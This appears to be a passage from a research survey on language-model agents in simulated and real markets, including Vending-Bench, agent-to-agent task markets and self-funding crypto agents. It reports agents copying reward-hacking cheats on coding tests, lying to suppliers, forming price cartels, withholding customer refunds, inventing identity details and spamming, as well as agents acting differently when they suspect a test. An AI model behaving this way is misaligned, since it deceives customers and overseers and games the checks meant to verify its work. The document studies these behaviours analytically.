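Copying success and correcting failure both mattered far more than the auction. This is fairly good evidence that bankruptcy and replacement can improve agents' work when the reward depends on the quality of the result. But a language model rewrote the failed prompts to fix what had gone wrong, so the corrections involved more than blind selection. The market that Pilgrim and colleagues built did not include this kind of rewriting.

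### Agents that buy work from each other

A buyer can seldom check a finished report against a known correct answer. In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) built a market in which buyers have to judge the work themselves. Its 25 agents ran on five models, and each had one of five skills, such as coding or data science. Every agent received tasks from an imaginary client and had to hire another agent to do them. The tasks came from a pool of 234 real ones, which included writing documents and querying data.

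Sellers submitted secret bids, and the buyer chose one based on price, proposal and reputation. The contract guaranteed the seller half the bid, and after looking at the work, the buyer decided how much of the rest to pay. If a seller bid $10, the buyer could keep up to $5 by claiming to be dissatisfied. But the market recorded what each buyer paid, and sellers could see that record before bidding on the buyer's next task.

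When agents traded tasks, the value of a completed task, adjusted for quality and minus computing costs, was 1.58 times as high as when they did their own. Trade also reduced wealth inequality. Payment did not reliably reflect quality. Buyers recognized excellent work and obvious failures, but for work that scored between 0 and 0.5 out of 1, the correlation between quality and payment was only 0.16. Sellers received less than 95% of the bid on 14% of tasks with adequate work (a score of at least 0.5).

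Buyers with better payment records ended up richer, with a correlation of 0.438. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the market gradually marginalizes bad payers, which is plausible because sellers had good reason to avoid them. But payment records account for only about 19% of the variation in wealth, and the correlation may partly have other causes. A more capable model might both earn more and judge work more accurately, and an agent that is already rich can better afford to pay in full.

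Selection probably contributed little to these results. Every six rounds, the market removed the poorest agent and copied the richest. The experiments lasted 24 rounds, so at most four of the 25 agents could have been replacements. Most of the gain must have come from agents hiring others with suitable skills. The link between honest payment and wealth shows what selection might favor over more rounds.

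In a harsher version, the market replaced three agents every three rounds, six times the rate in the milder version. Both the quality of the work and the agents' wealth fell considerably. Liu and colleagues don't isolate the cause, but one likely reason is that good work in this market depended on repeated dealings. A far higher fraction of trading partners both bought from and sold to each other than chance would produce, and a reputation is worth less to an agent that may disappear in three rounds. Wealth is also a poorer guide to ability after three rounds than after six, so faster selection probably copied more agents that had just been lucky.

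When agents could see which model their trading partners ran on, they traded much less with agents on other models, and neither quality nor wealth improved as expected.

### Copying a teammate's cheat

Replacing bankrupt agents changes a population gradually, but agents that can read each other's work can copy a strategy within one round, without any bankruptcies. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this kind of copying, with 20,111 agents. The experiments involved no money, but an automatic check labeled each agent's code as accepted or rejected, much as a payer might.

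The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit a particular test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly. An agent could cheat by writing code that recognized the faulty test and returned the expected wrong answer. In the team experiments, agents could open a file showing their teammates' code from the previous round, usually with its label.

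When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even without seeing an example, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading a sentence saying that code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated when the shared file was empty.

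An accepted cheat could spread because it shows other agents how to cheat, or because labeling it as accepted suggests that cheating is allowed. Vaid tested the label's effect by showing agents the same cheat with different labels. In one experiment, 96% copied an accepted cheat, but only 68% did so when they also read below it that an audit had reversed the decision. So both the label and the example mattered. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. A payer who rejects bad work avoids paying for it, but other agents may still learn from it if it stays in the shared file.

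An honest teammate's warning about the faulty test worked best early. When the cheat had no label, 20% of agents cheated after the warning, compared with 82% once the system had accepted the cheat.

Vaid also placed a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, even though no work in these networks was labeled as accepted. But when the agents moved to a second problem, none of them cheated. In a smaller experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on their next problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. The difference nearly vanished when a new agent took over with only the first one's notes. An owner who copied an agent along with its whole conversation would probably preserve the tendency to cheat better than one who passed on only its notes.

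Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tested other models and other ways of cheating and found nearly the opposite ranking of companies. Claude Opus 4.7 often copied cheats, while GPT-5.5 almost never did. Together, the two studies provide little evidence about which company's models are more honest.

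Hu and colleagues also found that genuine solutions usually diluted the cheating as agents passed code along, but that cheating could persist on hard tasks, where genuine solutions were scarce. An agent that assigned tasks could come to favor the cheaters because their code passed more tests. This is close to market selection, since the cheaters would get more work without anyone intending to reward cheating. Having an agent review the code let fewer cheats through, though some reviewers also rejected honest work.

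Vaid's test is an extreme case of bad verification, because honest code could never pass it. If acceptance had been the agents' only source of income, every honest agent would have gone bankrupt. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. The recommended remedy is to accept code only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see.

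### What the payer checks

Differences in who judged the work, and how well, explain the experiments' results better than their other differences, such as tasks, models and number of rounds.

| Experiment | Who judged the work | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues, accuracy market | Researchers, by comparing every answer with the correct one | Accuracy rose to 94% |
| Pilgrim and colleagues, token market | Nobody | Accuracy fell to 10% |
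| Qi and colleagues | The test for each task, applied to the final result | Average accuracy in finance was 52.5%, compared with 45% for one agent |
| Liu and colleagues | The buyer, without seeing the true score | Trade created more value, but 14% of adequate work was underpaid |
| Vaid | An automatic test with a mistake in it | 94% copied an accepted cheat |

Few customers check everything. Suppose customers in the accuracy market had checked only a share q of the answers. The average fine for a wrong answer would then have been 500q, and an agent would have broken even at an accuracy of

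p = 1 − 0.2/q.

| Share of answers checked | Accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|
| All | 80% |
| Half | 60% |
| A quarter | 20% |
| A fifth | 0% |

With fewer checks than that, an agent that is always wrong makes a profit. More accurate agents would still earn more, but selection would almost stop, because in this experiment a new agent could enter only when another went bankrupt. Larger fines can make up for rarer checks, at least if the agents can afford them.

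Customers also have to check the right thing. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) studied a market like car repair, where only the seller knows what the buyer needs. All the agents ran on GPT-5.1. Half the buyers had a big problem and half had a small one, and solving either was worth 10. A large treatment cost the seller 6 and solved either problem, while a small treatment cost 2 and solved only small ones.

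In one version, buyers could verify which treatment they had received. Sellers without any particular instructions charged about 4 for the small treatment and 7 for the large one, for a profit of 2 on the small and 1 on the large. This gave them a reason to sell everyone the small treatment, and fraud was widespread. A buyer who always got the small treatment would earn an average of 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1, less than the 1.6 available for staying out of the market. Buyers took part anyway, apparently because the prices looked low. When the rules instead obliged sellers to solve the problem, every buyer took part and nobody with a big problem got the small treatment, though sellers still overcharged. A guarantee that the treatment would work helped buyers much more than knowing which treatment they had received. These markets had no bankruptcies, so they are evidence of how agents behave but not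 of which would survive.

Without any verification, buyers have only sellers' claims to go on. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents that rewrote their own strategies for such a market became more deceptive and won more contracts. Ratings from earlier buyers can partly substitute for verification. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) simulated a used-car market in which one fraudster controlled up to nine of the twelve sellers and replaced any whose rating fell too low. Even with nine sellers, the fraudster got only 10% to 17% of the revenue. But honest sellers suffered too, because buyers became suspicious and made about 40% fewer bids than when there were three fraudulent sellers.

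Bankruptcy can leave customers worse off even when quality isn't in doubt. Karten and colleagues also simulated a market in which five firms sold identical goods and a firm closed permanently when its cash fell below zero. Firms run by Gemini 3 Flash undercut each other until they sold below cost, and 87% of them went bankrupt. The survivors then charged more than three times what the goods cost them. Firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 charged a little under twice the cost, and none went bankrupt. When customers could compare all five firms instead of three, price wars became harder to prevent, and most firms failed whichever model ran them.

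## Language-model agents that run simulated businesses

The experimental markets mostly gave agents puzzles or short tasks. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in commercial jobs, gives them a whole business to run, usually a vending machine. The agent has to find suppliers, bargain, set prices and answer complaints, so it has many opportunities to cheat, and several of the highest-earning agents have done so. Cheating may have increased their earnings, or capable models may be better at everything, including cheating, and might have earned nearly as much without it.

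### A year with one vending machine

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent gets $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine in San Francisco. It searches for wholesalers, orders by email, moves stock from a storeroom to the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week, among other things. Some suppliers try to overcharge or change the terms of a deal, reliable ones can go out of business, and unhappy customers write to demand refunds.

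The survival condition is easy to meet. The agent pays $2 a day for the location, so $500 would cover 250 days without a single sale, and the run ends early only if the agent misses the fee for more than ten days in a row. The score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year, not counting the cost of running the model. The benchmark doesn't replicate successful agents, so it can show which conduct earns more but not which conduct would spread. Epoch AI reports an estimate by Andon that a good human strategy could reach about $63,000, four times the best average of any model by September 2026.

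In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing vending machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but Andon scores each one separately. Rivals force prices down, so an agent's Arena balance can't be compared with the balance it reaches alone.

The agent's instructions are to maximize profit, and they add that at the end of the year "you will be judged solely on your bank account balance." Claude World's description of a test from early 2026 also quotes the phrase "do whatever it takes." An agent that ignores a refund request is therefore doing more or less what its owner asked. The results are weak evidence of how the same models would treat customers under ordinary instructions, but better evidence of what an owner who cares only about profit would get. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) mentions separate research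 in which instructions that explicitly banned coercion reduced the worst coercive behavior across the models tested.

### Cheating and skill in early 2026

Claude Opus 4.6 was the first model to attract wide attention for its conduct in the benchmark. Operating alone, it averaged about $8,000, while Gemini 3 Pro averaged just under $5,500, according to Futurism. It told one supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, although it was also buying from other suppliers, and got a 40% discount. In the Arena, it recruited all three rivals into a price-fixing cartel.

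TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* correctly credited some of Opus 4.6's profit to bending the rules. Unpaid refunds saved "hundreds of dollars," according to the model's own review of the year, and it had made about $7,500. The false claim to the supplier was probably worth more because the resulting 40% discount applied to every later order, though the agent placed only one more order with that supplier.

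In the next comparison, the more honest model made more money in the Arena. Claude Opus 4.7 also invented quotes from other suppliers and paid none of the hundreds of refund requests it received, while GPT-5.5 quoted real prices and refunded every customer. When each model ran its business alone, however, Opus 4.7 averaged $10,937 and GPT-5.5 only $7,524, so whether honesty appears more profitable depends on which result one emphasizes. Andon also found that GPT-5.5 had taken part in price cartels.

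Claude Opus 4.8 followed in May. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that it showed none of its predecessors' deception and did less price-fixing, but made much less money than Opus 4.7. This is not strong evidence that honesty reduces profit, because most of the model's failures were unrelated to scruples. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership." It often left its vending machine mostly empty, and in the Arena it priced Coke well above its rivals and kept the price there after sales stopped.

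Bargaining is the exception. Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and invented quotes may have helped. But Opus 4.8 did much better when Andon lowered its reasoning effort from the maximum. At the maximum, it wrote about five times as many reasoning tokens, which filled its working memory and forced it to summarize its past more than twice as often. Andon suspects that it was forgetting things, which would account for much of the difference.

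Claude Fable 5, released in June, cheated more but finished behind Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it lied to a supplier about a lower quote and planned to make a rival depend on it for stock so that it could dictate the rival's prices. It was the only model to propose price-fixing in five Arena runs. Opus 4.8 accepted some of these proposals, but GPT-5.5 accepted none.

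In other business simulations at Andon, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to collude, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent its rivals about six times as many emails, and a larger share of them was about coordination, so the number of emails explains only part of the difference.

### Broken truces and unpaid refunds

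In July, Andon ran an Arena with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to TechCrunch, as quoted by Reece (2026), Sol persuaded the others to sell for no less than $2.15 and then cut its own price to $2.14. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Opus's water sales then fell to zero overnight and that Opus accused Sol of manipulation. The same source adds that when Opus matched the $2.14 price, Sol complained to management and asked for Opus to be fined or disqualified, but management sent the same automatic reply to every message and never intervened.

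A cent matters this much because Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest machine. Suppose 90 customers a day buy a drink, and the three agents split them evenly when their prices are equal.

| Situation | Daily profit of the agent that breaks the truce | Daily profit of each rival | Price customers pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All keep to $2.15 | $19.50 | $19.50 | $2.15 |
| One cuts to $2.14 | $57.60 | $0 | $2.14 |
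| All match $2.14 | $19.20 | $19.20 | $2.14 |
| Price war down to $1.60 | $3.00 | $3.00 | $1.60 |

A truce that holds raises every member's profit, so it does not put the organizer ahead of the others. This may be why Fable 5's cartels did not win it the Arena. Breaking a truce puts an agent ahead, at least for a day, which fits Schaffer's argument about selection on relative profit. But two or three days of a price war erase the one-day gain of $38.10.

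Andon counted 11 truces broken by Opus 5 across all runs, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3. TechFeed describes a case in which Opus 5 dropped an agreement with Kimi K3 and kept quiet about it for a week, while both of Kimi's rivals undercut it. Breaking truces harms anyone who makes a deal with Opus but helps customers, who paid higher prices because of the truce. In the example, a price war saves them $49.50 a day compared with the cartel. The number of broken truces is therefore a poor measure of an agent's cost to the public, and the number of truces agreed would be a better one. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games.

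Unpaid refunds are a simpler case, since the customer loses what the agent keeps and the external-cost ratio is about 1. Over the six games, Opus 5 paid customers a total of $8.54, while Sol paid $655, or about $109 a game. In one game, Opus reasoned that ignoring the emails would save money and tokens, and that there was no clear penalty. It was probably right about the penalty, because success was judged only by money and a customer without a refund could not turn to a court or bank.

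Sol won even though it paid some refunds, according to TechRepublic. If Opus had paid customers as much as Sol did, it would have ended each game about $108 poorer. Refusing refunds therefore probably left Opus with more money, but not enough to beat Sol.

Press reports have confused these results with a different score. Opus 5 also set a record of $11,182 in Vending-Bench 2, but it had no rivals in those runs, so neither cartels nor broken truces can have contributed to that score. TechRepublic nevertheless describes it as the outcome of a competitive year in which Opus broke agreements with rivals. The record was only $245 above the average for Opus 4.7, and Andon's leaderboard gives a margin of error of more than $1,000 for each figure.

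### Honest and dishonest models in September

GPT-6 Astra soon beat that record by more than $4,000, and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it never lied. The table shows each model's average balance when it ran a machine alone. Some of the conduct in the last column occurred in Arena games.

| Model | Balance alone | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
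| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes, ignored refund requests, joined cartels |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Invented quotes, paid no refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Paid some refunds, proposed a price floor and broke it |
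| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Lied to suppliers, avoided refunds, organized a cartel |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices, paid refunds |

The most honest models are at both the top and the bottom of the table, so honesty doesn't separate high earners from low ones. Newer models tend to earn more, whatever their conduct. The table doesn't rule out that each model would earn somewhat more by lying than by being honest.

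Comparing a model with its predecessor is only a little better. In the Arena, Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, whereas Opus 5 had always joined in. Opus 5.5 also made about $1,900 less than Opus 5 when each ran the only machine, but its refusal to collude can't explain that drop, because it had nobody to collude with. In the September Arena, Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Sol all refrained from colluding. GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530 and won three of the four games, while Opus 5.5 averaged $8,094, slightly more than Grok 4.7.

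The best evidence that lying is profitable comes from single deals. Models often misremember prices, so Andon counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had asked its old supplier for and failed to get. The new supplier matched the false price. Saving 35 cents per soda comes to almost $1,300 a year for an agent that sells ten a day.

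That supplier might also have given a discount to an agent that asked for one, or that collected a real quote from a third supplier. GPT-6 Astra beat every other model without lying, so it must have found low enough prices honestly. A good test would be to run the same model with and without an instruction to quote only real prices, and compare the balances. Until someone does this, the most likely interpretation is that lying to suppliers earns a useful amount in this simulation, but skill earns far more.

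Computing costs may matter more than either to an owner deciding which agent to copy. Fees for a simulated year are $810 with GPT-6 Astra, $476 with Opus 5.5 and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting these fees shrinks Astra's lead over GPT-6 Sol from $1,087 to $381. If only computing is scarce, $810 pays for one machine run by Astra or seven run by GPT-6 Sol. The seven would finish the year with about $101,000 in total, compared with $15,500 for Astra. A profit-seeking owner would therefore copy GPT-6 Sol, the model that lies, because it is cheaper to run, and lying would spread as a correlated trait even if it earned nothing.

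### Agents that suspect a simulation

Many of these agents suspected or knew that their customers were not real. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund "since customers are part of the simulation anyway." Opus 4.8 noted that the rules let competitors exchange messages, and treated this as permission to coordinate prices. On another occasion it refused to collude because collusion was "probably against the rules." Andon contrasts this with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rejected collusion on ethical grounds.

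The same agents might not behave well in a real shop. According to TechFeed, Lukas Petersson of Andon argues that nobody has established that a model can reliably tell a simulation from a real business. Even in the simulation, Fable 5 refused to do some things, such as commit insurance fraud when Andon tried to get it to. Andon speculates that the model avoids what is easy to detect more than what is harmful, but warns against reading too much into one test. TechFeed also reports that Anthropic, which makes Claude, had found less deception in Opus 5 than in its other recent models. The two findings are compatible because Anthropic's audits put the model in different situations.

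Suspicion can also make an agent poorer. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognized the benchmark and remembered from the paper about it that every product had a set price sensitivity and a base level of sales. It interpreted a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and finished twelfth. Some of this caution was reasonable, because the simulation contains dishonest suppliers.

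Even in AI companies' own safety tests, the size of the effect of evaluation awareness on behavior is unknown. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic's investigators linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. But Anthropic said little about how the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. The effect is also unknown for Vending-Bench. Andon Labs has also begun to run businesses with real customers, as in *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where an agent can no longer correctly excuse its behavior on the grounds that the business is simulated.

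### Training a model to win customers

Vending-Bench compares finished models, which differ in many ways at once. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) instead trained models to win over an audience and measured what else changed. They used two small open models, one Qwen and one Llama, to write sales pitches for products, campaign messages for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Another language model simulated an audience of people with different backgrounds, who chose the message they preferred from competing versions. El and Zou then trained the two models on the winning messages, and in one version of the method also trained them to predict the audience's comments.

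The largest changes that El and Zou highlight are as follows.

| Task | Gain in success | What else increased |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Elections | 4.9% more of the vote | Disinformation, by 22.3%, and populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | Disinformation, by 188.6%, and encouragement of harmful behavior, by 16.3% |

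These increases are relative to the models' behavior before training. A 188.6% increase means nearly three times as much disinformation, which could still be a small share of all posts if disinformation was rare before training. The increases are more troubling because the models had explicit instructions to remain truthful, and training on success apparently weakened the effect of those instructions.

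The audience judged success from the messages alone. No buyer received a product, found that the pitch was false and asked for a refund. If buyers could do that, a modest amount of checking might remove the incentive to lie. Suppose that every sale by the trained model involved a lie and that every buyer who caught one got a full refund. Buyers would have to catch only about 6% of the lies to cancel a 6.3% gain in sales.

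The experiment also doesn't show that deception caused the gains. Training on winning messages might make the writing more vivid and confident, which could both win customers and lead to more false claims. To test this, a researcher could remove the false claims from the winning messages and show the edited versions to the same audience. If the messages still won, deception would be a side effect of the training, like the loss of accuracy in the market that charged for tokens. Customers would be misled either way, but if deception were only a side effect, an owner could remove it without losing sales.

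Agents can also become more deceptive without anyone retraining the underlying model. This happened in a study by Ying and colleagues, where agents rewrote their own strategies to win contracts. Clients chose the winners but could not check the agents' claims beforehand, so they could not reject an agent for lying.

No agent had to go bankrupt for this to happen, so the change falls under the second term of the Price equation. If an owner also copied the agents that won the most contracts, and those were the more deceptive ones, selection would make the population even less honest.

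## Language-model agents that pay for their own servers

Agents in Vending-Bench handle simulated money, but since late 2024 several projects have given language-model agents real money, or a way to raise it, and left them to pay for their own computing. None of the projects with published accounts has produced an agent that covered its costs from customers' payments alone. Most agents that kept running did so because traders speculated in their tokens, or because a founder or research team covered their costs.

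### Spore.fun and the sale of coins

Marvin Tong and the blockchain company Phala Network opened Spore.fun on December 25, 2024. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) describes each agent as a language model with a memory, a cryptocurrency wallet and an account on the social network X. Each agent ran inside a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot read, and it paid rent for that space from its own funds.

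A new agent raised money by launching a meme coin and promoting it on X. A meme coin is a token with no business behind it, and its price depends on attention. If the total market value of the agent's coins reached $500,000, the agent could reproduce. The program then copied the agent's settings with random changes, for example to how often it posted, and launched a child agent with its own coin. An agent that had not reached the target by a deadline, such as 14 days, was supposed to shut itself down and leave its money to a common fund.

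The $500,000 was a valuation, not income. If a billion coins exist and the latest buyer paid a twentieth of a cent per coin, the coins are worth $500,000 on paper, even if that buyer spent only $50. An agent could therefore earn the right to reproduce without being paid anything close to that sum.

The original agent had two child agents, Adam and Eve. Six agents followed in the third generation, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By May 18, 2025, the original was the only one of the 14 agents still running. Its coins were worth $1.1 million and its wallet held about $114,000, enough to pay for a server for years.

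Hu and Rong don't describe any agent that sold a service. The original agent posted 17,214 times in four months, mostly in reply to other people, and some of its followers presumably enjoyed the posts. But its money came from people who bought coins, mostly hoping to resell them for more, and the gains from such resales are transfers from later buyers.

Attention also seems to have mattered more than anything in an agent's settings. Adam's and Eve's coins drew large sums almost immediately, before either agent could have shown any ability. Snipers, some of them bots, watched the public wallets that paid for each launch and bought up new coins in the same block, which left little for ordinary buyers. The developers rewrote the launch procedure twice in response, so the most important adaptation in the experiment came from human programmers rather than mutation.

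Spore.fun was typical of a larger market. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) surveyed more than 1,900 cryptocurrency projects that advertised AI and studied ten in detail. Most of the agents did not trade on their own. The median return was negative on every platform, while the top 1% of profitable wallets took 81.4% of the gains. The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence of Autonomous* reports that token holders in the study lost $191.7 million in total.

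*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) concludes that agents maximizing their returns speculate in tokens instead of providing services. It cites a study of what AI tokens are used for, which is better evidence of what people chose to build than of what agents would choose. The conclusion still fits Baumol's view that rewards determine the kind of work people do, because a coin launch could raise more in a day than most of the agents described below have earned from customers in months.

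### Automaton and its missing accounts

Conway Research's *Automaton*, which its founder Sigil Wen promoted in February 2026, is a program that anyone can download for free. Its central rule is "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." When it first starts, the program creates a cryptocurrency wallet and reads an opening instruction from its owner. The model then repeatedly considers its balance and history, chooses an action, carries it out and checks the result. *Automaton* can write code, rent servers, register web addresses and edit most of its own program.

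An agent with plenty of money uses an expensive model. As its balance falls, it switches to a cheaper one and drops inessential tasks. If the balance keeps falling, it does as little as possible while looking for "any path to revenue", and it stops when the balance reaches zero. A successful agent can rent another server, put money in a new wallet and start a child agent with its own instructions.

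In its description of the program, Conway Research treats an agent's survival as proof of usefulness, since an agent that "stops creating value" supposedly runs out of computing. But email spammers stayed in business for years. The program includes a written constitution meant to close this gap, which forbids spam, fraud and deception and requires the agent to accept death before harming anyone. The agent cannot edit the constitution, but it may still disobey it. In El and Zou's experiment, models trained to win customers became more deceptive despite instructions to stay truthful. The license also lets owners change the program, so an owner can delete the constitution and, if it was costing the agent money, have more to spend on copies.

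Nobody seems to have published what these agents earn. In an interview summarized in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Wen said thousands of them were running, judging by how often they checked for updates. He also said he was buying server credits $1,000 at a time, that the agents used them up within minutes, and that he had reached the limit on his personal credit cards. His account is good evidence of demand for free computing, but an agent whose servers Wen pays for hasn't met the survival condition, however long it runs.

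Wen was vague about which strategies made money, because an agent with a profitable strategy would not advertise it. Although this reasonably justifies keeping a trading strategy secret, it is a weak reason not to publish total income.

Public payment records don't supply the missing evidence either. Many agents pay for data and computing through x402, a system that settles each purchase on a blockchain in tokens meant to hold the value of a dollar. Its promoters cite hundreds of millions of payments. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that this count is weak evidence of real use, because an intermediary covers the network fee and the ledger does not show who controls each wallet. An owner whose agents pay each other can therefore produce a long record of sales for almost nothing.

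### What happened to the six agents with $600

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a Japanese team gave six agents $600 each. None earned enough to keep going before its money ran out, and from May 9, 2026, the team kept them running with an allowance of $15 a day. This contradicts a popular story that five of the agents died and the sixth supported itself for five months. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* repeats that story from a thread on X and warns readers to check the original.

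The supposed survivor is an agent called sami, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and publishes its own accounts. According to *Week 1* (sami openlife, 2026), in its first week sami wrote 32 articles, had one piece of code accepted by a software project, earned nothing and had $499 left. At that rate, $600 would have lasted about 42 days, until around May 7, two days before the allowance began. Much of the early spending was wasted on waking the agent every five minutes to look for tasks, which by sami's account used 85% of its budget at first.

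Sami's later accounts are less reliable. A post by samiopenlife, *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, gives a budget of $30 a day and income of $50 from building a bot for one client. The $2,370 is 79 times $30, so the agent probably multiplied its supposed budget by its age in days instead of adding up its bills. On Masumori and colleagues' figures, $600 plus the allowance would have totaled about $1,140 by day 79.

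The $50 is also hard to classify. Masumori and colleagues count a $5 book sale in mid-June as the first income that any of the agents earned outside tasks the team had assigned, so the team may have arranged the earlier job. By August 2, sami had sold six books for $30, three of them to one reader, as samiopenlife (2026) reports in *What It's Like When the Third One Sells*. Including the $50, sami earned $80 in 129 days, or 62 cents a day, about 4% of its allowance.

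Sami did try other things. GitHub, a code-sharing site, banned Sami's account in the first week, and two blogging sites later did the same. An online market for agents rejected all its bids. People helped throughout. The team created accounts and repaired failures, and collaborators provided new servers after the GitHub ban. Masumori and colleagues think the agents failed partly because websites expect human users who have phone numbers and can pass tests meant to keep out bots. They also found that a model that does an assigned task well is much worse at finding a task worth doing. Finding one is a different skill from running a vending machine, where someone has already chosen the business.

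### A shared wallet, a radio station and 2,000 blog posts

In another trial, four agents based on Claude, Codex, Gemini and Grok shared a wallet of €100. They had a budget of €1.50 a day and were to stop when the balance reached zero. dutchaiagency's *We started as four AI agents with $100. Now we're two* (2026) reports that they offered code reviews for $25 and small repairs for $60. By early May, they had earned nothing and spent $1.

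Market selection did not reduce the number of agents from four to two. The wallet still held about $114, and only $1 had left it, so the agents' owner or someone else must have been paying for most of the computing. Two days later, nearly all the money went to another address.

Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of real radio stations. One agent negotiated payment from a sponsor, according to Rogue AI Agent Tracker's *Week ending May 22*, a bulletin that a language model writes automatically. The sponsor was a real customer, though it may have paid partly to appear in an unusual experiment.

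The highest income in a single week came from mass production. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) cites a report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts in a week and made about $200, or about ten cents a post. That income could cover the cost of a cheap model and so support an agent indefinitely. But posts produced at that rate are unlikely to be worth much to readers, and they compete for attention with posts that took someone a day to write. Machine-written sites that carry advertising have the same economics.

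Inverted Passion's *Asking agents to make money to survive* describes a test in which another language model imitated the internet. Each agent had instructions to make money "by any means necessary" and a warning that it would die when its tokens ran out. One agent started with 10,000 tokens and the other with a million, and neither earned anything. The poorer agent refused to cheat and used up almost its whole budget. The richer one cheated by inventing a name, address and date of birth to register for paid work. One run of each agent is far too little to establish a pattern, and both agents suspected they were in a simulation.

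### Spam from agents that need money

The largest trial so far is iLands, a network where users create agents that socialize, make things and look for work. Its founder, Kaixin Tang, said in a statement reproduced by Smith (2026) in September that a new agent gets credits worth $3 to $10 and spends about 23 cents a day on average. At that rate, the credits last 13 to 43 days. When they run out, the agent is suspended until someone adds more. Tang said there were more than 27,000 agents, of which 173 were suspended. The company was covering much of the cost, so the agents were under less pressure to earn than their emails suggested.

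Those emails went to journalists, lawyers and academics. In Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), a freelance writer describes receiving more than a dozen pitches in three days, most asking about $25 to do the kind of research he does for a living. The philosopher Jeff Sebo says in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) that he received about 40 in a week. One agent offered to describe what was visible on street maps, and another offered journalists a story about how almost nobody was buying what agents were selling.

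Some of the work was useful. The first email to Tedium's writer correctly pointed out, for free, that his website repeated a myth. In October iLands advertised several sales, including $25 for a history of a railway tunnel and $105 for helping a business get noticed locally. The five sales with stated prices totaled $275. The company counted 77,508 active agents at the time, and if each still spent 23 cents a day, $275 would run them all for about 22 minutes. There were surely other sales, but the company had every reason to advertise the best ones.

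A rough calculation shows why the emails make sense for an agent. According to one iLands agent, a short reply costs it about ten credits, or one cent. If the recipient spends ten seconds on the email and their time is worth $25 an hour, the email uses about seven cents' worth of their time. A $25 sale covers an average agent's expenses for 109 days, so an agent that sent ten emails a day could survive on one sale per 1,090 emails. Those emails would use about $76 worth of recipients' time. The external-cost ratio is therefore about 3, much lower than that of traditional spam but still well above 1.

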